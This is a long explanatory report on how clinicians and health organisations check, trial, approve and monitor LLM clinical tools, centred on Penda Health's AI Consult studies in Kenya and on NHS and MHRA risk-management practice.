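Finding an old heart scan in a long record might take a clinician 12 minutes unaided. With the tool, it might take one minute to ask and one to open the note that the tool quotes. If 10% of answers fail and the clinician then has to search unaided, the average time with the tool is 3.2 minutes, so it saves a lot of time. Weighing conflicting trials might take 30 minutes unaided. If asking takes two minutes, checking takes 25 and 30% of answers fail, the average time with the tool is 36 minutes, which is six minutes longer than working unaided.

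| Task | What checking requires | Does the tool save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a particular result in a long record | Opening the quoted note | Usually |
| Find the guideline that covers an unusual problem | Reading the relevant passage | Usually |
| Look up one drug dose | Opening the drug reference | Rarely, since the clinician could start there |
| Confirm that a record mentions no previous bleed | Searching all the notes | Little, unless a reliable search is available |
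| Combine conflicting studies into a recommendation | Reading and weighing the studies | Often not |

Using the tool saves little time on some common tasks because the answers take a long time to check. A claim that something is absent from the record is short and easy to believe, but the clinician can confirm it only by searching everything the tool should have read. Checking that a summary is complete requires the same search.

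The available data suggest that LLMs save a modest amount of time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues spent 519 seconds per case with an LLM and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians in the CORA study were much faster, at an estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or about 75 to 113 seconds each, including the unaided answer and a rating of every cited passage. That speed depended on multiple-choice questions and highlighted text, and physicians were still misled by wrong answers with convincing citations. Neither study timed physicians using all four questions to check an answer.

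Clinicians are more likely to defer to a tool when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. They are therefore most likely to skip the checks that take the most work. If a clinician doesn't have time to check an answer that could do serious harm, it is safer to ask the tool for something easier to check, or to ask a colleague.

A tool can also be useful without saving time. If it suggests a diagnosis that the clinician had missed, ten minutes of checking may be worthwhile even though the consultation takes longer. The CORA physicians corrected 110 answers that they would otherwise have left wrong or had to reconsider without help.

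Clinicians can also save time by first checking the claim that would change the decision if it were false. The doctor choosing an anticoagulant began with the links because they were easiest to check. If she had started with what was unusual about her patient and searched the guideline for "antiphospholipid", she could have rejected apixaban within a minute or two, before opening the trial.

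## What happened when the tool reviewed clinicians' work in real clinics

The tool can also check the clinician's work, rather than the reverse. The clinician examines the patient, writes the notes and makes a plan as usual, and the tool reads the notes and raises an alert only when it finds a problem. Nobody has to decide when to consult it, and the clinician has formed an opinion before any advice appears. But the tool reads the clinician's diagnosis along with the facts, so the absence of an alert only weakly supports the plan.

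Most of the evidence from real patients on this arrangement comes from AI Consult, the tool at Penda Health. Penda runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe on their own.

### How AI Consult works

The first version, introduced in 2024, had a button that clinicians pressed for advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of consultations in eight months, and warns that overconfident clinicians tend not to ask for advice. The second version runs automatically, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

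When a clinical officer types in a patient's symptoms and examination findings and moves to the next field, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. The same check runs when the officer leaves the field for the main complaint, tests, diagnosis or medicines.

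| Signal | Meaning | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concerns | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red pop-up | A safety-critical problem | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After a red alert, the officer can change the plan, which triggers a new check, or leave it as it was.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example from Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool flagged his fast heart rate with a yellow alert, a level she could ignore. The alert led her to listen to his heart, and she heard an abnormal sound. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

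Much of the design work concerned timing. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered the next check before the officer had finished typing, causing a string of inappropriate pop-ups. Without a green tick, officers waited in case an alert was still coming.

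### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at 15 of its clinics. For the other half, the software ran without showing its alerts. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

After a settling-in month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, by the raters' standard, about 29% of visits with the tool still included a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% included a treatment error, compared with 57% without it.

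The study's main weakness is that the raters saw only the records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490 for those without it, and a physician may judge the same care more favorably when the note is fuller. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. Among the roughly 40% of patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

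OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. Random assignment and blinded rating limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the results, but that involvement is a good reason to want a trial run without the company.

Raters found errors about twice as often when the tool's last check was red as when it was green. They found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the last diagnosis check was red and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. Errors were still common after a green check, so it doesn't prove that the plan is right.

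#### What it took to get clinicians to respond

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved. At first this "left in red" rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts did little better than those who couldn't. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic as coaches and told clinicians how their own rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the tool group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been due to chance, to 13%.

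Installing the software was clearly not enough by itself. But coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed slow and unreliable alerts during the first month.

The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell in the tool group, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, and the study can't fully separate these explanations.

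The tool also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 minutes without it.

### The randomised trial

The strongest test of AI Consult is a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers to use the same patient record system either with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025, and the main analysis covered 9,347 of them.

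Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians, who also didn't know the patient's group, judged each reported event.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08; below 1 favours the tool). The data are compatible with effects from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. NPR describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but before adjustment, failures were slightly more common with the tool.

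#### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

The most likely explanation is that the trial randomised officers, and the two groups' patients ended up unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whatever the officer does, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more of its patients there will look worse.

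An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic but appears to raise them overall, because most of its patients are at clinic A, where failures are more common. The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect because it compares patients within the same clinic, but it is still too imprecise to rule out no effect.

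Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

#### Why the trial could have missed a benefit

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only comments on notes. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Scaling up the trial's own sample-size calculation suggests that detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients. For rarer events such as hospital admissions and deaths, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 would be needed. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000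 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, and Penda had offered some version of AI Consult since February 2024. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used it before the trial and may have kept what they learned, which would make the groups more alike.

Treatment failure is also an imperfect measure of good care. In the 2025 study, patients given inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given appropriate medication (7.9% vs. 12.3%). An unnecessary antibiotic may satisfy a patient who would otherwise have gone to another clinic.

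#### Better notes, similar prescriptions

Physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated those written with the tool more highly. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. However, the system let officers copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may come from text the tool wrote.

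Prescribing barely differed between the groups. Among patients with a fever, antibiotic use was correct for 42% with the tool and 46% without it. Among patients given malaria drugs, officers prescribed them without a positive test to 6 of 30 with the tool and 7 of 29 without it. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment in the tool group and 24% in the group without it. All these differences could be due to chance, and the groups were small, so the trial may have missed some effects of the tool. But these results show no sign of the improvement in prescribing that one would expect from the notes.

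Antibiotic spending was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. The researchers added this analysis after the trial.

### How officers responded to serious alerts

An expert panel examined 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or somewhat unsafe. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

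The last figure could suggest that officers followed bad advice, but the trial's counts show something else:

| What the officer did | Cases | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Most of the responses that the panel criticised came from officers who followed the advice only partly or ignored it. For red alerts, then, the usual problem was that officers made too little use of good advice, as in the NOHARM study of US physicians. Officers also did not reliably pick out bad advice. The panel rated 42 outputs unsafe or somewhat unsafe but approved of only 18 refusals, so officers rejected at most 18 of those 42 with its approval.

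The panel worked from records, so it may have been too harsh. An officer might have known that the pharmacy had run out of a drug or that the patient couldn't pay for a test. The review also covered only cases where the tool raised a red alert, so it gives no estimate of how many serious problems the tool missed.

#### When harmful advice agrees with the clinician

Results for the older, button-operated version seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024. They found hallucinations in 3.4% of responses and potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%, although they judged 99% of responses consistent with local guidelines. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites this as a case of high average performance hiding rare harm.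 Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. At least part of this gap has a simpler explanation than a preference for bad advice. When the team re-examined the 37 cases with major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, whereas acting on beneficial advice usually means changing the plan. The more worrying conclusion is that a tool meant to catch a clinician's errors can approve them instead.

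### What the trial shows about safety

Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in their abstract. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 14 died or went to hospital, compared with 17 among those whose clinicians did not have it. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. This is good evidence that the tool did not often cause serious harm.

The study doesn't rule out rare harm. Even if the tool seriously harmed none of the 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,600, using the usual 95% limit. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 patients annually. The researchers did not set a limit in advance for how much worse the tool could be and still count as safe, and they warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof that the two groups were equally safe. Denniston, a co-author, goes further in the University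 of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, saying the study shows that clinics can integrate AI safely.

The trial also left out patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom a wrong or delayed response is most dangerous. A 14-day follow-up would miss most of the harm from an overlooked cancer.

Two deaths during the 2025 study show another way this arrangement can fail. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software raised several red alerts, but the clinician was in the group that couldn't see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. It recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

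### When a physician sees the same patient

The Kenyan studies leave open whether better notes mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this directly at two clinics in Nigeria. For each of 660 patient visits, a community health worker drafted a plan, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both of the health worker's plans. In the 491 visits used for these ratings, the plans appeared in random order without labels.

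After getting the tool's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they thought the tool improved care in 95% of visits. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Slightly fewer of the revised plans left out a needed medicine, but the health workers ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

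Laboratory results were no more encouraging. After the LLM's feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one positive.

Academic physicians who read the records of 59 selected patients found errors about 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of about four points, which could be chance. The academics may have been better judges, since much of the disagreement concerned untreated high blood pressure, whose harm comes later. But the physicians on site knew things about the patients that the records left out. The largest gains in the Kenyan studies were also measured by reading records, so they may overstate the benefit to patients.

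The health workers did little to filter the tool's advice, even though the researchers had told them it could be wrong. According to the published averages, they followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 classified the recommendations and the physician's plan was not always right.

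The Nigerian study can't show whether patients recovered faster, since nobody received treatment based on the LLM's advice. The Kenyan trial followed patients but had too few treatment failures to settle the question. Agweyu and colleagues also cite two randomised trials published in 2026, but both tested chatbots rather than software that reviews a clinician's notes. One chatbot was for primary care and the other was for the move from primary to specialist care.

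### Hospitals, specialists and richer countries

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A Kenyan clinical officer may have no senior colleague to ask, so a second opinion from software could help more there than in a clinic with several doctors. But Penda, a private urban network with regular audits and a good record system, is not typical of Kenya. Clinics with weaker care have more room to improve but less of the support that Penda needed to make the tool work.

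Experienced doctors working in their own field probably have fewer gaps for such a tool to fill. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians made plans and then saw AI recommendations. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of primary care cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones. With only nine physicians, this is weak evidence that review is most useful when doctors work outside their usual area. The paper also cites a prospective study of outpatients in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's. The extra tests seen in Nigeria could therefore become expensive in countries where tests are easy to order.

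*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest trial in specialist medicine, which compared LLM-assisted care with usual care for complex patients. The aim was to make up for a shortage of subspecialists rather than to check routine notes for mistakes.

Hospital patients are sicker than clinic patients, so a hospital trial would record more deaths and complications and could detect a benefit with fewer patients. But the tool's task would be harder, because a hospital record is much longer than the note from a clinic visit.

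Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly for its speed. Current models are much stronger and should raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer problems. But the panel already considered more than nine in ten of the reviewed red-alert outputs safe and appropriate, and officers fully followed only one in five. A better model would do little to raise that share unless the clinic also found out why its staff ignore good advice or follow only part of it.

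## How an organisation tests, approves and monitors a tool

Penda's software logged every alert, so the organisation knew that more than a third of visits were ending with a red alert unresolved. No single clinician there could have known this. A clinician can check individual answers, but only an organisation can test a tool before anyone relies on it, count its errors across thousands of patients, and withdraw it if there are too many.

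### Deciding what the tool is for

The organisation first has to choose how much to permit. A usable permission specifies the users, the patients, the task, the information the tool will receive and the action that follows, because "clinical decision support" alone is too vague to test. For example, it might say, "Doctors on the medical wards may ask the tool for possible diagnoses in adults whose first tests have not explained their symptoms. They may not use it for children, drug doses or prognosis." A narrow permission gives up some of the benefit, but the organisation can test it on a manageable number of cases and widen it later.

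In February 2025 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on hallucinations with clinicians, regulators and AI experts. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, some participants suggested sorting uses into three zones. In "no-go areas", where errors could be severe, LLMs should never work without human oversight. In "caution zones", such as notes and summaries, they could work under close supervision. "Safe zones" would include administration and help with research. The zones are a useful start, but a task's risk also depends on who uses the output, since a summary written for a billing clerk can be dangerous if a doctor uses it to choose a drug.

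An LLM can produce content outside its permitted use even when that use is written down. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes tests of TORTUS, a product that drafts notes from spoken consultations. About 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the product's purpose when guardrails weren't active, compared with 20% when they were. An organisation therefore has to test what a tool does outside its permitted use as well as within it, and can't rely on a disclaimer instead.

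### Listing the hazards

A hazard log lists the ways a tool could harm a patient, how likely and how serious each one is, the controls against it and the person responsible. Here is an invented entry for a tool that summarises hospital records, with scores from 1 (lowest) to 5:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary reports a past blood clot in the lung that the patient never had |
| Possible cause | The model drops the "no" from "no clot seen" |
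| Possible harm | A doctor prescribes an anticoagulant and the patient has a serious bleed |
| Severity | 4 |
| Likelihood without controls | 3 |
| Risk without controls | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Controls | The summary links each diagnosis to its source, and the doctor opens the scan report before prescribing |
| Likelihood with controls | 2 |
| Remaining risk | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Person responsible | The clinical safety officer, by name |

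These controls lower the likelihood but not the severity, because the bleed is just as serious when the error is rare. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a rare death (5 × 1) the same score as a trivial error that appears in most summaries (1 × 5), so the most severe hazards need their own limit.

The likelihood should describe harm to patients, not just errors by the model. Participants in the MHRA workshop pointed out that current risk frameworks ignore how well users detect hallucinations. Suppose that 1 in 50 summaries contains an invented finding, that doctors miss a quarter of these, and that one in ten of the missed findings leads to harmful treatment:

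1/50 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 1/2,000

At 20,000 summaries a year, that would harm ten patients. If doctors missed three quarters of the invented findings, the number would rise to 30. A vendor can supply the rate of invented findings, but the organisation has to measure how often its own doctors miss them.

#### How the NHS does it

The NHS in England has had clinical risk management standards since 2009. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, both date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

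The manufacturer prepares a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough. It can reuse this safety case for every customer. Each organisation then writes its own, because the same tool carries different risks in an emergency department and a skin clinic. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, carries out the assessment.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies DCB0160 to one kind of generative AI. The organisation first assigns a clinical safety officer, then prepares a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. The guidance lists missing, incorrect and delayed information among the hazards, and warns that these products may acquire new functions unintentionally or through users' instructions.

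Many NHS organisations don't follow the standards. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations about their digital tools. Of the tools with assurance data, only 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance, although NHS guidance tells organisations not to adopt technology that doesn't meet the standards. These figures cover all digital tools, not just AI. Without the documents, nobody can show what risks the organisation considered, though the tool may still be safe.

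Lack of staff partly explains this. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, an August 2026 account of follow-up research, reports that NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, most of whom did the job alongside other duties. Trusts in Oskrochi's survey used an average of 107 tools. Dividing one average by the other gives about 80 tools per full-time officer, or roughly 20 working hours per tool each year, which is enough to keep a hazard log up to date but not to audit hundreds of cases.

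The standards also predate LLMs. NHS England is reviewing them, and its focus groups identified AI governance and monitoring after deployment among the gaps.

### How the UK regulator tested for hallucinations

The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA and developers test products together to see where regulation needs to change. The workshop was a discussion, but it drew on tests of SmartGuideline, a retrieval tool that answers clinicians' questions from UK guidelines and drug information. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* gives the final results.

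Licensed doctors each received a question based on the guidelines or the national drug formulary. They answered it with either SmartGuideline or GPT-4o, without knowing which. Reviewers then checked every answer by hand.

| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Early version: hallucinations | 0 of 413 | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Early version: no answer | 35 of 413 (8.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Later version: hallucinations | 0 of 436 | 23 of 436 (5.3%) |
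| Later version: no answer | 5 of 436 (1.1%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

The early version avoided hallucinations partly by refusing to answer, even when it had the information. The developers reduced these refusals without causing any hallucinations that the reviewers could find. Some refusals still depended on how the question was worded. The tool could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs referral, but had no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

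The comparison favoured SmartGuideline because the questions came from the sources it searches. Reviewers also found that 12 of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations involved correct information that the source material didn't support. SmartGuideline had no hallucinations in 436 answers, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 145.

The MHRA and the developer scored the risk of each tool by multiplying likelihood by severity. GPT-4o scored 3 × 3 = 9, which they classed as high, and SmartGuideline scored 2 × 1 = 2. They gave SmartGuideline's refusals the lowest severity because a clinician can't act on an answer that was never given. This is reasonable for refusals, which a clinician can see, but the test counted nothing else as an omission. A fluent answer that left out a vital drug interaction would not have been counted as one. Workshop participants argued that missing information can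 harm patients as much as a hallucination, particularly when clinicians don't know it is missing.

A hospital can copy most of the method by hiding the identity of the tools, checking answers by hand, tracing the cause of each serious error, and counting refusals separately from hallucinations. It should add a count of what each answer leaves out.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, identify a major gap in the evidence on how tools perform locally, which such trials can fill. According to the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial can show whether the data are available, how much is missing, how performance drifts, how long the tool takes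 and how often it raises alerts.

Live notes are often harder for a tool than the notes in a test set. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent trial of a tool that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The tool did worse on 884 live notes than it had on old ones, which the researchers attribute to changes in the patients and in how staff wrote their notes. Its severity grades matched those of human reviewers in only 62% of notes.

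Both of TORTUS's safeguards worked in offline tests. In a silent run on real consultations, the safeguard that removes hallucinated content still worked, but the one that stops users from manipulating the tool had no significant effect, because ordinary clinicians rarely try to manipulate it.

The organisation has to decide in advance who will look at the hidden output and when. If the tool flags a heart attack that the doctor has missed, someone should be able to intervene. This could happen, since one of the patients who died during Penda's 2025 study had red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. A reviewer who checks the most serious alerts the same day would reduce the danger, but would also slightly change the care that the trial is measuring.

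A silent trial can't show how clinicians will react to the tool, and it can miss practical problems. Many of Penda's clinicians had slow systems, which delayed the advice. Testing before deployment had missed this, and Korom and colleagues discovered it only by watching clinicians at work.

Chatbots are harder to test this way, because they do nothing until someone types a question. A hospital could instead collect questions that its doctors send to specialists, put them to the chatbot, and compare its answers with the specialists' replies. The NOHARM benchmark was built in a similar way.

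*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that silent trials have received less attention than model development or formal testing in clinics. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, McCradden said she would like them to become mandatory.

### The paired-error audit

A silent trial shows how often the tool is wrong. To judge how useful the tool will be as a second opinion, the organisation also needs to know whether the tool and its clinicians get the same cases wrong. Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without the tool, the tool answers the same cases from the same information, and reviewers score both against a reference standard.

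Their invented example is the one used earlier to count errors. Of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the tool in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, which is the double-fault rate. If the clinician's errors (9.5% overall) and the tool's (7.5%) were independent, both would be wrong in

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases.

The observed 1.5% is 2.1 times that. The tool is wrong in 16% of the cases that the clinician gets wrong (15 of 95), which are the cases where the clinician most needs it, but in only 7% of those that the clinician gets right (60 of 905).

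Some overlap is normal, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. The versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. In mammography, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

#### Why two equally accurate tools can differ in value

Suppose two tools are each wrong in 75 of 1,000 cases, and the clinician is wrong in 95. Tool A shares 7 errors with the clinician and tool B shares 60. The last two rows use the earlier net-error calculation for choosing questions, with an adoption rate of 64%.

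| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's errors that the tool could correct | 88 | 35 |
| Cases where only the tool is wrong | 68 | 15 |
| Errors with the tool, at 65% resistance | about 62 | about 78 |
| Errors with the tool, at 35% resistance | about 83 | about 82 |

Although the two tools are equally accurate, tool A is clearly the better choice at 65% resistance. Its advantage disappears at 35%. Tool A gives more good corrections but also more misleading advice, so it helps more only if clinicians accept right advice more readily than wrong advice. An audit of unaided clinicians can't measure that, so Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the tool.

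#### How much 1,000 cases can show

If 1% of cases involve a serious harm, an audit of 1,000 cases will contain only about ten of them on average, and chance alone could make the number anything from about 4 to 17. If the audit finds no case in which the clinician and the tool both made a serious error, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as about 1 in 330.

Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if its double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. In the example, that limit is about 0.86%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, so the tool fails. But Amoei and colleagues calculate that even a tool whose errors really were independent of the clinician's would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. To pass with 1,000 cases, the tool and the clinician could share no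 more than about two errors.

If two reviewers spend ten minutes each on a case, an audit of 1,000 cases takes about 330 hours. An audit of 20,000 takes about 6,700 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, and few hospitals could spare that much staff time. When the result is inconclusive, Amoei and colleagues recommend either reviewing more cases or restricting the tool's use.

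The suggested limit is also flawed because it is relative. Suppose a much better tool is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, and the clinician, who is wrong in 95, also gets five of those 10 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about one, so the tool fails for having five times the expected number. Yet it could correct 90 of the clinician's 95 mistakes. An organisation should also limit the number of shared errors, and give that limit more weight than the ratio.

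The audit is still a proposal. According to Amoei and colleagues, nobody has published this breakdown for unaided clinicians and a fixed LLM on an organisation's own cases.

### Setting limits before seeing the results

Before the silent trial and audit begin, the organisation should write down what results would make it reject the tool. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on the project can start to see a 4% rate of severe errors as acceptable.

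Deciding what the limit should be is harder. Some of the MHRA's experts wanted automatic transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. An organisation could sensibly start with how often its own staff make the same error, and set stricter limits for errors that could kill.

The MHRA's second report also distinguishes statistically detectable changes from clinically important ones. With 50,000 notes, a rise in misspelled names from 1.0% to 1.2% would be statistically significant but would hardly justify withdrawing a tool. Two extra missed allergies in 200 notes might justify withdrawal, even though no statistical test would detect the increase.

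A tool can meet its overall limits and still perform poorly for particular groups of patients. DeepX, a developer of dermatology AI in the same programme, explored how to detect and correct weaker performance on under-represented skin tones. If the organisation sees few patients from such a group, it may have to collect extra cases, or exclude the group from the permitted use until it has collected them.

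### Training users and giving them time

There is little evidence that general AI courses help users catch errors, so training time is probably better used on the particular tool. Users need to know what the organisation permits, which errors its own tests found, and how to report a problem. Workshop participants noted that many clinicians don't know they can report faulty software and AI through the Yellow Card scheme, which is better known for reporting drug side effects.

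Even trained clinicians can't review properly without enough time. The Mount Sinai summaries contained about 60 factual claims each. Checking each claim for ten seconds would take ten minutes per summary, so a doctor with 12 to sign would need two hours. If the rota allows 20 minutes, most of the claims will go unchecked, whatever the policy requires. The organisation can allow more time, shorten the summaries, or specify the few items that doctors must always check, such as allergies, anticoagulants and new diagnoses. A hazard log that lists "doctor reviews the output" as a control should also record how many minutes the doctor has.

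These controls do not cover clinicians' personal use of chatbots. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells clinicians to use only products that their organisation has approved. But a chatbot on a doctor's own phone is not in any hazard log, and the hospital has no record of its use to audit. A ban is almost impossible to enforce. Providing an approved tool that is just as quick will probably reduce personal use more, and anonymous surveys can show whether staff have switched.

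### What to measure once the tool is in use

Four measures are worth collecting, because each has a weakness that another can partly make up for.

The override rate is the share of the tool's recommendations that clinicians reject. Software can usually record it automatically, but a falling rate has two possible explanations. The tool may have improved, or clinicians may have stopped checking. An invented example with 1,000 recommendations shows both:

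| | At the start | Tool improves | Clinicians stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 60 | 24 | 20 |
| Right ones rejected | 90 | 56 | 60 |
| Override rate | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong ones accepted | 40 | 16 | 80 |

The override rate falls from 15% to 8% in both cases, but the number of wrong recommendations that clinicians accept falls by more than half in one and doubles in the other.

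In the AI Airlock, a monitoring system called FAMOS recorded how often readers at two NHS sites agreed with an older, non-generative type of AI that reads chest X-rays. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow, where the readers were four trainees working irregular hours, including nights. It stayed fairly stable in Leeds, where three experienced radiographers and one trainee worked office hours. MHRA suggests automation bias as a possible cause, and fatigue and inexperience make that plausible. But these were interim results from four readers per site, and a single reader could have produced the trend, so the data can't establish the "pattern of over-reliance" that MHRA's report later describes.

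#### Sampling the errors

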